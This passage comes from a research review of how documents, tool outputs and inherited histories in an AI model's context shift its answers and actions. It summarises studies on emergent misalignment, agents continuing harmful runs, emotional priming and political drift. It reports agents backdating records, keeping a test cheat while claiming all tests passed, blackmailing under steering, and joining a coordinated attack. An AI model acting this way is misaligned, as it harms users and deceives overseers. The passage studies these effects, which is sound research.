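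Naming a product can't fully explain the shift, because reviews of the right product should then have made the model more likely to choose it. Reviews of the wrong product multiplied the odds of the model choosing it by about 3.7. If reviews of the right product had had an equal effect in its favor, the probability of choosing the wrong one would have fallen from 9.1% to about 2.6%. Instead, it rose slightly. Perhaps any reviews distract the model from the specifications, and naming a product adds to that error when the product is wrong and offsets it when the product is right. Testing reviews of a third product that was not on offer would have shown the effect of distraction alone.

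### False claims and the ceiling on true ones

For the wind-energy claims, the five models read a passage about some other activity and then accepted or rejected a statement. Average acceptance of false claims rose from 13.7% to 28.2%, while acceptance of true statements barely changed, from 88.6% to 88.8%. The increase for false claims was 14.2 percentage points larger, with an interval from 5.2 to 23.0. Zheng and colleagues see this as evidence against a general increase in willingness to accept statements, but they note that acceptance of true statements had less room to rise.

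A rough calculation shows how much that could matter. The odds of accepting a false claim rose by a factor of about 2.5:

(0.282 / 0.718) ÷ (0.137 / 0.863) ≈ 2.5

Applying the same factor to the true statements would raise their acceptance by 6.4 points, from 88.6% to about 95%. A uniform push toward acceptance would therefore produce a difference of about 8 points between false and true statements, which is more than half of the observed 14.2 and lies inside the interval. Acceptance of the true statements did not rise as this explanation predicts, so the explanation is probably incomplete, but the data can't rule it out with much confidence.

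The passages themselves raise a larger doubt. One false claim is that the oil in a wind turbine's gearbox needs changing every 500 hours. The passage printed with it never mentions wind energy, but it describes a sawmill conveyor whose gearbox needed frequent, complete changes of lubricating fluid, the same kind of maintenance as in the claim. The matching true statement is only that geared turbines need lubricating oil, which the model hardly needed the passage to believe.

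If the other passages resemble this one, they make the false claims more plausible by analogy. An analogy is still a poor reason to accept a false statement about turbines, but being swayed by one differs from being swayed by unrelated text. The experiment has no neutral passages to distinguish the two. The researchers could also have tested this by shuffling the existing passages, so that the one about the sawmill came before a claim about house prices.

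### Passages from a tool, and reminders

When a user hands over a document and then asks a question, it is natural to assume that the document is relevant. Psychologists have long argued over whether this assumption explains some apparent errors people make. Schwarz (2004) argues in *Errors of judgment and the logic of conversation* that experiments often present irrelevant information in a way that implies it is relevant. In one experiment from *Base rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation*, 44 German students relied more on uninformative details about a person when a psychologist had supposedly written them than when a computer had supposedly drawn them at random.

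Others doubt that explanation. In *Does the Dilution Effect Have a Conversational Basis?*, Kemmelmeier (2007) studied a related error, in which irrelevant details make people's judgments less extreme. An experiment with 224 people and a meta-analysis gave the conversational explanation little support.

Zheng and colleagues tested something close to this by delivering the organizational passages as the output of a tool call instead of a document from the user. They used one format and the five open-weight models, and they wrote the tool call themselves, so the models didn't initiate the search. Four of the models still became more cautious after passages about failures and less cautious after passages about successes. The researchers conclude that delivering the passages through a tool doesn't reliably remove their influence.

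The average gap between the two accounts fell considerably, from 50 points to about 19. Gemma's gap stayed at 37 points, while those of the two Qwen models and Llama fell by half or more. This fits the idea that a document from the user carries an implied recommendation. But the passage's position and the structure of the conversation also changed, so the change in source may not be the reason.

Mistral was the exception. Failures described in the user's document had made it more cautious, but here it became 13.9 points less cautious after reading about failures and 12.9 points less cautious after reading about successes. These shifts are so similar that the accounts' content seems to have made no difference, although comparing failures only with no text would suggest that it did. Mistral may have been reacting to the tool call or to the presence of any text, and a neutral tool output could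 have tested this.

Reminders helped somewhat. When the instructions asked the five models to evaluate outside information critically, the average effect of failures fell from 14.1 to 8.9 points, though the reduction was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests. The effect of successes rose slightly. Part of the improvement came from the baseline, since the reminder also made models more cautious when they had read nothing. The gap between the two accounts, which doesn't depend on the baseline, fell only from 35.6 to 31.7 points. On the Reddit tasks, a request to remain objective narrowed the gap between opposing opinions by 15 to 20%. But Shaw and colleagues found that an instruction to ignore morally irrelevant details increased the effect in two small models.

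Zheng and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, a more thorough remedy in which the agent gathers information in one context, then makes the decision in a fresh one that contains only the relevant facts and their sources. In their experiments, the passage came immediately before the decision, and none of the passages was harmful. The agent that found the fraud thread, by contrast, takes several more steps before it decides about the email. If the thread acts like an account of things going wrong, these results suggest the agent would be more cautious at that point, provided the influence lasts that long.

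## Harmful answers read as documents or continued as a pattern

None of the passages in those experiments was harmful. Research on emergent misalignment shows that harmful text can change how a model answers unrelated questions, but the original experiments trained models on that text instead of placing it in their context. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with insecure code. The trained model gave misaligned answers to harmless questions 20% of the time, such as that AI should enslave humans, while the original model never gave misaligned answers.

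The insecure code alone doesn't explain this, because training on the same code did not have a similar effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code, say for a class. Betley and colleagues suggest that the intent the examples imply matters more than their content. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes one version of this idea, in which training on bad examples shifts the model's estimate of the kind of author it is modeling, and the shift applies to every subject at once. In the paper's experiments, adding a pattern of internal activity that existed before the training made a model without such training give misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

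Some of these findings are fragile. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that a few good examples seemed to cure the misalignment almost at once, but that this was largely an artifact of response length. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), Dubiński, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on a mixture of 90% insecure code and 10% ordinary helpful conversation. The model gave misaligned answers to plain questions less than 0.4% of the time, but 25.0% of the time when the system prompt included an instruction to format its answer like code. They also found that GPT-4.1, after training on the "for a class" version, was misaligned when the questions contained cues from that training.

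In 2025, Afonin and colleagues reported that a few narrow harmful examples in the context could produce broad misalignment without training. This would be worrying for agents, since every page they open enters the context. But as *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* points out, earlier experiments of this kind put the harmful answers in a series of questions and answers and left the last answer blank, so the model was also being prompted to write more harmful text.

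### Eight harmful answers in two formats

*Harmful Content Is Not Enough*, an August 2026 study by Liu and colleagues, compares reading harmful answers as documents with continuing them as a pattern. In the example format, the model saw eight user questions with harmful answers, laid out as the assistant's replies, followed by a new question with a blank for its answer. In the document format, it saw the same eight answers word for word as excerpts to consult, without the users' questions. The answers gave reckless advice about either money or extreme sports.

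For each subject, the researchers drew ten separate sets of eight answers and followed each set with 64 questions. Some questions touched on money, danger or health, so the researchers also analyzed a strict subset of 35 that did not. These covered topics such as wishes and philosophy. The main model was Gemini 3.1 Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer counted as misaligned if it scored below 30 for alignment and at least 50 for coherence.

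The table gives the share of misaligned answers. The gaps are in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals, and come from unrounded figures.

| Harmful advice | Questions | Examples | Documents | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | All 64 | 30.6% | 0.6% | 30.0 (19.8 to 41.1) |
| Finance | 35 unrelated | 28.6% | 1.1% | 27.4 (14.9 to 41.4) |
| Sports | All 64 | 32.3% | 0.8% | 31.6 (22.0 to 41.6) |
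| Sports | 35 unrelated | 31.4% | 1.4% | 30.0 (17.7 to 43.1) |

One question came from someone who felt isolated after moving abroad. After seeing harmful answers as examples, Gemini advised cutting off all contact with friends and family back home, but when it had read them as documents, it called the feeling normal and suggested learning a few phrases of the language.

The gap went in the same direction in all ten sets for both subjects. If the format made no difference, ten out of ten would happen only about once in 500 tries. Dropping the incoherence rule widened the gap to more than 33 points for each subject, so the rule didn't create it.

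Two people also rated 320 of the answers without knowing which format had produced them, and a third settled their six disagreements. They rated 31.3% of the finance-example answers and 26.3% of the sports-example answers as misaligned, but only one of the 160 document answers. The judge flagged about 85% of the answers that people considered misaligned and rarely flagged others.

These gaps measure the difference between treating harmful text as behavior to continue and treating it as information. They don't measure the effect of exposure, because the model read harmful text in both formats.

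### An instruction to continue

The two formats differ in several ways, so Liu and colleagues varied one difference at a time, using a single set of financial advice and 128 answers for each version.

| How the eight answers appeared | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Examples with the last answer left blank | 37.5% |
| Documents | 0.0% |
| Questions and answers labeled as negative examples | 0.0% |
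| Questions and answers labeled as cases involving third parties | 0.8% |
| A log of an assistant's replies | 3.9% |
| The same log, with an instruction to imitate it | 52.3% |
| Documents, with an instruction to imitate them | 68.0% |

Formatting the text as questions and answers made almost no difference by itself. Telling the model to imitate the documents gave them a stronger effect than the original examples had.

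Another experiment tested harmful and safe advice, each with and without this instruction. The safe documents covered the same subject in the same style, and each matched the length of its harmful counterpart to within two words. On the 35 unrelated questions, harmful documents with the instruction led to misaligned answers 54.3% of the time for both finance and sports. Without the instruction, harmful documents led to no misaligned answers for finance and one in 70 (1.4%) for sports. Safe documents led to none, with or without the instruction.

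Comparing the harmful documents with the safe ones, both without the instruction, measures the effect of exposure. The estimate is zero for finance and 1.4 points for sports, but 70 answers are too few to rule out an effect of a few points.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary instruction following would produce much the same pattern, since a model told to imitate good or bad advice gives advice of the same kind. Still, the imitation reaches strikingly far, from investment tips to loneliness. It also occurs without examples. When the researchers only described a misaligned persona to Gemini, it gave misaligned answers 68.8% of the time for the finance persona and 42.2% for the sports one.

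They also looked for a matching pattern inside a small open-weight model and found activity that tracked the combination of harmful content and an instruction to imitate. Adding or subtracting that activity did not reliably change the answers, so the behavioral result doesn't establish that the model revises its idea of who it is.

### The model's own replies and tool outputs

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the position of the harmful advice in a conversation matters, placing it either in the assistant's earlier replies or in tool outputs. The last message contained one of 35 new questions, with or without an instruction to continue in the same manner. Each figure below is the share of 105 answers that were misaligned.

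| Model | Advice | Own replies | Own replies, told to continue | Tool outputs | Tool outputs, told to continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Finance | 4.8% | 52.4% | 0.0% | 44.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Sports | 1.0% | 45.7% | 1.0% | 45.7% |
| Grok 4.1 | Finance | 0.0% | 35.2% | 0.0% | 1.0% |
| Grok 4.1 | Sports | 0.0% | 19.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% |

Gemini followed the instruction about equally well wherever the advice came from. Grok mostly followed it only when the advice was presented as its own earlier replies. In that case, when asked how society should treat criminals, Grok recommended executing all of them, but when the harmful advice came from tool outputs, it declined to continue the pattern and wrote about rehabilitation. The difference in Grok is large but not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, partly because the questions fall into only seven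 groups.

The columns without an instruction matter more for incidental exposure. These models hardly treated their own harmful replies as a pattern to continue. On the same 35 questions, Gemini gave misaligned answers at least 53% of the time when the prompt was a series of examples ending in a blank, but at most 4.8% of the time when the examples were real replies in the conversation. The blank has little purpose except for the model to fill it in the same way, whereas a new question after a past reply doesn't imply that the next answer should match.

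The agent receives the forum thread on defrauding the elderly as a tool output, with no request to imitate it. That arrangement produced almost no misalignment here. An agent that has already sent several unapproved emails is at greater risk if the software resumes its run with an instruction to carry on as before. The instruction may be innocent, since the person who wrote it may not have known what the earlier steps were.

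Telling a model where harmful text came from can counteract an instruction to continue its pattern. In four tests on Gemini, the model gave misaligned answers 40 to 56% of the time when user messages urged it to continue the harmful pattern. Adding a system message that marked the text as untrusted evidence reduced this to 0 of 105 answers in every test. Liu and colleagues did not try attacks designed to defeat that message.

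### Retrieved documents and other models

Liu and colleagues gave Gemini the top eight search results from a collection that was half harmful and half safe, and asked it harmless questions on the same subject as the documents. When the results were presented as evidence, Gemini gave unsafe answers to 1.0% of finance questions and 2.6% of sports questions. When it was instructed to follow the documents' behavior, the rates were 18.8% and 54.5%. In experiments by Nawal and colleagues, where the user's request was itself harmful, related pages had a large effect without any instruction to imitate them.

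Retrieved documents had a weaker effect on unrelated questions. With finance documents, 4.5% of coherent answers were misaligned when the instruction was included and none were when it was omitted, though the difference was not significant after correction. With sports documents and the instruction, the rate was 50%, but only 22 answers were coherent.

Most of the models tested showed no gap between examples and documents:

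- Grok showed gaps of 10.9 points for finance and 12.5 points for false beliefs.
- Kimi K2.5 showed a gap of about 6 points for false beliefs and almost none for finance.
- GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Qwen3.5 gave no misaligned answers in either format, but the researchers collected only 32 answers per format from each.
- A range of open-weight Qwen and Mistral models showed no consistent gap, even with up to 128 examples. Most refused or became incoherent.

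Gemini gave misaligned answers less often after many harmful financial examples than after a few. The rate was about 40% with two to eight examples and 8% with 64, as refusals became more common. The test used a single series of examples, so their content may explain some of the decline.

Models sometimes gave misaligned answers after reading harmful material as documents. When the sports advice excerpts appeared as a plain transcript, 11.4% of answers to the 35 new questions were misaligned. With 128 pieces of sports advice, Qwen3-32B gave misaligned answers 7.7% of the time when the advice was presented as documents and 9.6% when it was presented as examples. Neither result has a harmless control of the same form, so the cause could be the harmful content, the format or the length. These results are exceptions among many at or near zero, but a follow-up study should examine them first.

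The judge also missed many failures in the later experiments. One person checked 80 answers, chosen to include difficult cases, and confirmed all 14 failures that the judge had flagged but found 20 more. All 20 came from runs with an instruction to continue the harmful pattern. In Gemini's conversations with that instruction, the person considered all 11 sampled answers misaligned, while the judge had flagged two. The rates near 50% may therefore be too low. The same person found no misaligned answers among the 23 sampled from runs without the instruction, so there is no sign that the judge missed an exposure effect, although the sample is small.

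### Agents that take over a flawed run

Liu and colleagues scored answers to questions, but an agent that gives good advice could still act badly. Several 2026 studies instead tested what a model does when it takes over a run that has already gone wrong. In these studies, the model's next decision concerns the same matter that went wrong earlier, so they test whether the model continues the bad behavior, not whether the behavior spreads to other tasks.

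*History Anchors* (Rodríguez Salgado, 2026) uses 100 scenarios, each with three harmful past actions and a choice of two safe and two harmful next actions. In one, the model has paid for a leaked exam and used it to plan its studying, and a classmate asks whether it will keep using the exam. With a neutral system prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 never chose a harmful action. Adding a one-sentence instruction to stay consistent with the earlier strategy raised the rate of harmful choices to between 91% and 98%. The models often chose the worse of the two harmful options, such as backdating a document to make discarded survey responses look like part of the original plan.

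When the same sentence followed three harmless actions, all 17 models made harmful choices at most 8% of the time. As in Gemini's answers about loneliness, the effect required both harmful content and an instruction to continue it. The smaller models from Anthropic and OpenAI were much less affected. Rodríguez Salgado suggests that larger models are better at following a demonstrated pattern, including a bad one.

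Gemini 3.1 Pro chose a harmful action 76% of the time even with the neutral prompt, and 47% when the options appeared in other orders. The same model almost never gave misaligned answers after its own harmful replies unless told to continue. Continuing to use a leaked exam is a much smaller step than going from bad investment advice to bad advice about friends, which may explain the difference. But no condition in the experiment combined a harmless history with the neutral prompt, so it is unclear how much of the 76% comes from the history and how much from Gemini's preferences among the options.

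The exact rates also seem to vary between experiments. Each came from one run per scenario, with the models' reasoning switched off. In a second experiment that appears to repeat the same condition, Opus 4.7 chose harmful actions about 70% of the time rather than 91%, and GPT-5.4 mini did so 5% of the time rather than 22%. The models named actions but did not carry them out.

In *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026) did let agents act. Their interest came from incidents in which OpenAI agents working on separate tasks exchanged plans on an unauthorized message board, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. These incidents don't show whether reading the board made agents join the attack, since agents with similar models and tasks might have reached the same plan independently.

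Wu, Ying and colleagues built 20 scenarios in which an agent could take a prohibited action with real effects inside an isolated system. A Qwen model modified to refuse less often began each harmful run and stopped just before the prohibited action took effect. Another model then took over and was told only to continue. In the four setups that kept the pending action in its original form, the new model carried out a prohibited action in 40 to 95% of scenarios, compared with 0 to 5% on normal tasks.

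Most of that difference can't be attributed to the inherited run alone, because the history also contained a user's harmful request. When the agents received that request directly, with no earlier run, the harm rate was 5 to 45 percentage points lower than after a takeover. This gap is the better estimate of what the inherited run added, but it still combines the effects of several things, including another model's reasoning, the evidence it had gathered and an action ready to execute. Each scenario ran only once in each setup, so a 5-point difference reflects a single scenario.

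An agent can also continue a bad course of action without a harmful request. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026), agents managed a simulated stock portfolio to maximize profit, while messages pressed them to favor the environment. Their drift score runs from 0, with all the money in stocks that serve the goal, to 1, with all of it in stocks that work against the goal. Newer models stayed near 0 for 30 steps when they started their own runs. After taking over a run in which the older GPT-4o-mini had drifted, Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash generally drifted further. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered, and only GPT-5.1 did so in a longer version where the goal changed partway through.

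Part of this inherited drift comes from the stocks the models took over. In the longer version, most models put new money into the right stocks but did not sell the wrong ones they had inherited. All the takeovers under pressure also continued the same GPT-4o-mini run, and there was no comparison with a run in which GPT-4o-mini had kept to the goal. In a simulated emergency room, only Qwen3-235B showed notable drift after a takeover under pressure. But the assigned goal there was to put insured patients first, and drifting meant treating the sickest first, so the models' own values may have affected the result.

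An agent's own history can have the same effect even when it contains nothing harmful. Menon and colleagues let models pursue profit for 15 steps, then changed the system prompt to make cutting emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning kept pursuing profit. Sonnet with reasoning switched to the new goal, as did the GPT and Gemini models.

The most recent models still have trouble taking over another model's flawed work. Wu, Pappu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence*, had models take over sessions in which a weaker model had cheated on a coding test or written a false record. To pass, the new model had to check the work, repair it and tell the team. The flagship models of Google, OpenAI and Anthropic passed 81% of these takeovers, compared with 97% when they started the same tasks themselves. Gemini 4 Argon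 passed 98% of the takeovers and Claude Opus 5.5 passed 64%. A takeover also requires finding and reporting another model's cheating, so the lower pass rate doesn't by itself mean that the session history made the models less honest.

In the coding tasks, these flagship models failed 56 of 165 takeovers. In 44 of the failures, the cheat was still in the final code, often even though the model had seen it. In one case, an earlier model had added a line that returned a wrong answer for one input so that the code would pass a faulty test. Opus 5.5 called the test a typo, kept the line and reported that all tests passed, while GPT-6 Astra deleted the line.

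Wu, Pappu and colleagues then showed the new model what its predecessor had changed. An edited test file survived in 1 of 18 runs, down from 17, so the models had mostly failed to notice that kind of cheat earlier. Code written to give a special answer for one test still survived in 16 of 24 runs, down from 22, even though the model had been shown the change.

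## Traumatic stories followed by a shopping task

Agents sometimes read upsetting text that contains no advice or commands, such as a survivor's account of an assault. Several teams have tested whether such text makes a model report anxiety or anger, and a few have then given the model a task. The model's answers to questionnaires change greatly, but the evidence that its actions change is weaker. The usual measure of effect size can also make small changes in a model look very large.

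In *Assessing and alleviating state anxiety in large language models*, Ben-Zion, Witte and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 a standard questionnaire that measures people's current anxiety. It has 20 items, such as "I am tense", each rated from 1 to 4, so the total runs from 20 to 80. For people, a total up to 37 counts as little or no anxiety and 45 or more as high. With nothing else in the prompt, GPT-4 averaged 30.8 over five runs, with a standard deviation of 3.96.

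The researchers then placed one of five traumatic stories, each about 300 words long, before each item. The stories were in the first person and based on a text used to train psychologists and psychiatrists. GPT-4 drafted them, and two of the researchers edited the drafts. The average score rose to 67.8.

The paper doesn't report Cohen's d, but its means and standard deviations are enough to calculate it. The last column compares each story with the baseline.

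| Story | Mean of five runs | Standard deviation | Rise in points | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car accident | 61.6 | 3.51 | 30.8 | 8.2 |
| Attack by a stranger | 63.6 | 2.20 | 32.8 | 10.2 |
| Ambush in a conflict | 65.0 | 3.94 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| Natural disaster | 71.4 | 2.07 | 40.6 | 12.8 |
| Military trauma | 77.2 | 1.79 | 46.4 | 15.1 |

The original social priming studies averaged 0.72.

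### What the anxiety score measures

These rises are relative to a no-text baseline. Ben-Zion and colleagues also tried a neutral text of about 300 words on legislatures with two chambers, and GPT-4 scored lower after it than after any of the stories, though the paper doesn't say by how much. So emotional content probably accounts for at least part of the rise. But the control matched the stories only in length. A first-person story about an ordinary bus ride would have been a better match because it would also have had a narrator.

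The researchers gave GPT-4 a first-person account of trauma and then told it to answer according to its "current state". Answering as the narrator is a reasonable response to that prompt, so the exposure was not incidental. The researchers also sent each item as a separate request with the story in front of it, so the experiment can't show that any state lasted even from one item to the next.

Adding a calming text after the story brought the score back down. A mindfulness exercise of similar length lowered the average to 44.4, although the 25 scores in the paper's table average 45.3. The most effective exercise, which GPT had written to suit chatbots, lowered it to 35.6. A passage from a vacuum cleaner manual had little effect. The score could track an internal state that the texts change, or it could just reflect the emotional tone of the prompt.

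*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested these possibilities more directly by injecting patterns associated with pain, fear or sadness into models' internal activity. The researchers compared the models' reports with the pattern present to their reports from the text alone. The reports fell into the same category in 99.7% of trials for a Llama model and in all trials for a Qwen model. Both models were small, and an injected pattern may differ from whatever a story produces, but the result suggests that such reports are mostly based on the text.

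In *From Prompts to Constructs*, Lin (2025) objects more broadly to giving models questionnaires designed for people. A score can be perfectly repeatable without measuring what the questionnaire measures in people. Some models agree with both "I am an extrovert" and "I am an introvert", and a model can score high on conscientiousness without being any more careful in its work. Even if GPT-4 gives the same anxious answers every time, researchers still have to show that those answers predict some of its other behavior.

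### Buying groceries after a story

The questionnaire study had no later task. In another 2025 experiment, Ben-Zion and a partly different team exposed agents to traumatic stories and then had them buy groceries. *Inducing State Anxiety in LLM Agents Reproduces Human-Like Biases in Consumer Decision-Making* reports that the nutritional quality of the baskets fell. This design is much closer to the question of what an agent does after reading a distressing page, because a purchase is an action and is unrelated to the story's subject.

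If the agent filled in the anxiety questionnaire before shopping, its statements that it was very tense would be in the context when it chose the food. It might then shop for the anxious person it had just described, even if the story alone would have had no effect. Running the task without the questionnaire would test this. The comparison should also include baskets bought after a neutral first-person story of the same length, since any story might distract the agent from the nutritional details.

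A fall in quality wouldn't show that the agent was stressed, either. People write a great deal about comfort eating, and a model trained on that writing could have learned to associate distressed narrators with ice cream. The link between stress and diet in people is real but weak. *Stress and eating behaviours in healthy adults*, a meta-analysis of 54 studies with 119,820 participants, found that stress was associated with a higher intake of unhealthy food (Hedges' g = 0.116) and a lower intake of healthy food (g = −0.111). Hedges' g is nearly the same as Cohen's d.

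### Dividing by sampling noise

Suppose a grocery basket gets a quality score from 0 to 1, and an agent's average falls by 0.10 after a traumatic story. If repeated runs of the same prompt have a standard deviation of 0.05, then

d = 0.10 / 0.05 = 2

This is about 17 times the human figure for unhealthy food, but it doesn't mean the agent reacted 17 times as strongly. In a study of people, the standard deviation mostly reflects how much shoppers differ in taste, habits and income, so a d of 2 would mean stress had moved the average shopper past nearly all the unstressed ones. For the agent, the standard deviation reflects only how much one model's output varies across repeats of the same request. If different households' baskets had a standard deviation of 0.25, the same fall of 0.10 would be a d of 0.4.

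This can be misleading, as the anxiety scores show. The story about an attack by a stranger raised GPT-4's score less than the ambush story did, but its d is larger because its five runs happened to vary less. Ben-Zion and colleagues set the temperature, which controls how random a model's choices are, to 0 so that GPT-4 would give nearly the same answer to the same prompt every time. Most of the remaining variation probably arose because they shuffled the answer options. The d of 15 is therefore largely the size of a story's effect relative to the effect of reordering those options.

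Saynova, Hansson and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Non-Replicable Social Science Studies with Language Models*, found the same problem when they ran 14 psychology experiments on four models, with 1,000 responses per setup. At the two lowest temperatures, 0.1 and 0.5, the effect size exceeded 4 in 12 cases and reached 21.6 in one. In the human replication project that supplied the experiments, no effect exceeded 2 in either the original studies or the replications. Effects mostly shrank as the temperature rose. In three cases, changing the temperature turned a significant effect into a significant one in the opposite direction.

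Saynova and colleagues attribute the inflation to the smaller spread, but a low temperature can also widen the gap between the averages. When a model chooses between two options, a temperature of T raises the odds to the power 1/T. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, an agent picks the healthier of two baskets 55% of the time after a neutral story and 45% after a traumatic one, which gives a d of 0.2. At a temperature of 0.1, the odds of 55 to 45 become (55/45)^10, or about 7.4 to 1, so the rates become 88% and 12% and d rises to about 2.4. At a temperature of 0, the agent would always pick one basket after the neutral story and the other after the traumatic one, and d would be undefined because the spread would be zero.

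More runs reduce the inflation that comes from publishing only significant results, but here they just produce a more precise estimate of the same misleading ratio.

Treating runs as independent participants is a separate mistake that makes the estimate look too certain. The anxiety study collected 25 scores after traumatic stories but used only five stories. If the 25 scores were independent, the 95% confidence interval for their average would be about ±2.6 points. An interval for traumatic stories in general should use the five story averages, which gives about ±8 points. Running each story a thousand more times would shrink the first interval almost to nothing but barely change the second. Even the wider interval applies only to one version of GPT-4 from late 2023.

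The questionnaire score still rose by 37 points, which is large on a scale that spans only 60. The fall of 0.10 in the basket score is harder to judge without knowing which foods the agent swapped, and d doesn't show that.

### Angry agents in a gambling game

Over a longer sequence of actions, an agent's reported emotion can be a poor guide to its behavior. In *Can Induced Emotion Bias LLM Behaviors in Sequential Decision Making?*, Ho, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had agents play the Iowa Gambling Task, in which a player draws from four decks over 100 rounds. Two decks pay $100 a draw but lose money in the long run because of their penalties. The other two pay $50 a draw and make money in the long run. The score is the number of draws from the profitable decks minus the number from the losing ones.

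Before the game, the model wrote a short scene meant to evoke happiness, sadness, anger or anxiety without naming the emotion. The researchers inserted the scene into the conversation as the model's own statement, which is even further from incidental exposure than the trauma stories. In the neutral condition, the agent played the game without a scene, so any difference could come from having a scene in the context at all, regardless of its emotion.

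In a preliminary test, six models rated the emotion on two scales, pleasantness and arousal. Angry scenes averaged a distance of 0.76 from the neutral point, out of a maximum of about 1.1. Four of the models then played the game, each with three agent designs. Despite the strong ratings, emotion had no significant average effect on their play. In studies of people, by contrast, a happy mood has led to faster gains early in the game.

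Anger did affect how some agents started. With the simplest design, Qwen2.5-7B settled on one deck about 11 rounds earlier when angry (d = −1.29, p = 0.0003), a difference unlikely to be due to chance even allowing for the 12 combinations of model and design. GPT-oss-20b settled later when angry (d = 0.85). These differences didn't consistently lead to better or worse choices in rounds 21 to 40, and anger had no significant effect on the score in those rounds for any of the 12 combinations.

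The d values are easier to interpret than those for the questionnaire, because each comes from games with different payoffs and scenes. But there were only 18 games per condition, so a d below about 0.68 couldn't reach significance, and a true effect of 0.3 would reach it only about one time in seven. Ho and colleagues' null result is therefore stronger evidence against large, consistent effects than against modest ones. The models tested also had at most about 20 billion parameters, making them far smaller than those behind today's leading agents.

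### Internal patterns and feelings

*A Push Down the Mountain* (2026) measured changes inside a model, which are different from changes in questionnaire scores or actions. A simulated trading agent read a document just before answering a request from the bank UBS. Some documents were four-page lists of disconnected words and phrases evoking loss, blame, gain or credit. Compared with a neutral document, each kind of list changed about 1,600 of 3,718 internal features in one layer of the model. But the loss and gain lists differed from each other on only 725 features, so much of the change may come from what the lists had in common, such as their odd form. Financial reports of losses and gains, which are closer to what a trading agent would normally read, barely differed in their effects on the features.

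Internal patterns linked to emotion can affect a model's actions when researchers manipulate them directly. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg, 2026) discusses an Anthropic experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a simulated company. Strengthening a pattern associated with desperation and suppressing one associated with calm raised the rate of blackmail from 22% to 72%, while doing the reverse lowered it to 0%. The experiment didn't test whether reading an upsetting page would shift these patterns enough to change behavior. *On Emotion-Sensitive Decision Making of Small Language Model Agents* (Lin, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports that inducing emotional patterns also changed small models' choices in strategic games, but often in unstable ways that didn't match what people would expect.

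Neither kind of evidence establishes that a model feels anything. Anthropic's researchers don't claim that Claude does. Ben-Zion and colleagues describe "state anxiety" as a metaphor for GPT-4's answers, although they also write of "taking Chat-GPT to therapy". *Functional Emotion Without Character* (2026) points out that a model can represent fear while attributing it to a user or a fictional character. An agent that has just read a survivor's account would need to represent the survivor's fear just to understand it.

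## Long political reading and changed answers

The traumatic stories were about 300 words long, but an agent that works for hours can read whole books. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested how that much reading affects a model's political answers. They asked models 51 survey questions, each a choice between supporting and opposing something, such as stricter gun control or the death penalty. The model then read one of 14 political texts, cut off at 80,000 words, and answered again. Seven of the texts lean conservative, including Edmund Burke's *Reflections on the Revolution in France* and *Mandate for Leadership 2025*, a policy plan for a conservative US government. The other seven lean progressive, including Marx's *Capital* and a 2010 speech by Bernie Sanders.

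In a second condition, an agent researched the same texts on the web. It usually read much less text, because such agents tend to collect short excerpts for copyright reasons.

The researchers also gave the models tasks in which using a tool implied a political position. In one, the model runs a border checkpoint and must approve or deny each applicant, including one who has no documents. A judge model, GPT-5-mini, then classified the action by which side of the immigration question it supported.

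The table shows the share of answers and tool choices that differed from the model's first ones, averaged over the texts.

| Model | Answers, after reading | Answers, after research | Tool choices, after reading | Tool choices, after research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 13.5% | 1.7% | 10.1% | 9.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.4% | 10.6% | 17.8% | 14.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.0% | 9.5% | 25.6% | 23.6% |
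| Grok 4 | 27.2% | 10.8% | 23.3% | 24.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 5.3% | 15.6% | 10.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 12.2% | 10.1% | 9.1% | 8.1% |

Some of these figures don't match the paper's results for individual texts. The individual results average 10.4% for GPT-5's answers after reading, compared with the reported 13.5%, and 32.5% for Grok's tool choices, compared with the reported 23.3%. All six models are now more than a year old.

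### How often a model disagrees with itself

A changed answer doesn't have to come from the reading. Suppose a model gives its usual answer to a question 90% of the time and the other answer 10% of the time. If someone asks twice with nothing in between, the two answers differ whenever one is the usual answer and the other is not:

P(different) = 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18

About 9 of the 51 answers would therefore change from test–retest noise alone, without any reading. GPT-5's 13.5% is what one would expect from a model that gives its usual answer 93% of the time, and Grok's 27.2% from one that does so 84% of the time.

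Geng and colleagues didn't measure this noise directly, because they never asked the questions twice without any reading. The research condition gives a rough upper limit, assuming that research doesn't make a model more consistent than usual. GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its answers after research, and none for five of the 14 texts. Its answers to these questions seem to vary very rarely by chance, so noise explains little of its change after reading. Noise could explain more of the change in the other models. If all the change after research was noise, it would equal 40% of the change after reading in Grok and over 80% in DeepSeek.

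The tool choices look much noisier. Reading up to 80,000 words changed GPT-5's choices about as often as brief web research did (10.1% versus 9.9%), and the same is true of Gemini and Grok. Most of those changes probably come from inconsistency in the model or in the judge, which might label the same action differently a second time. These averages are weak support for the paper's conclusion that shifts in stated views will carry over into what agents do.

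### Gross change and net change

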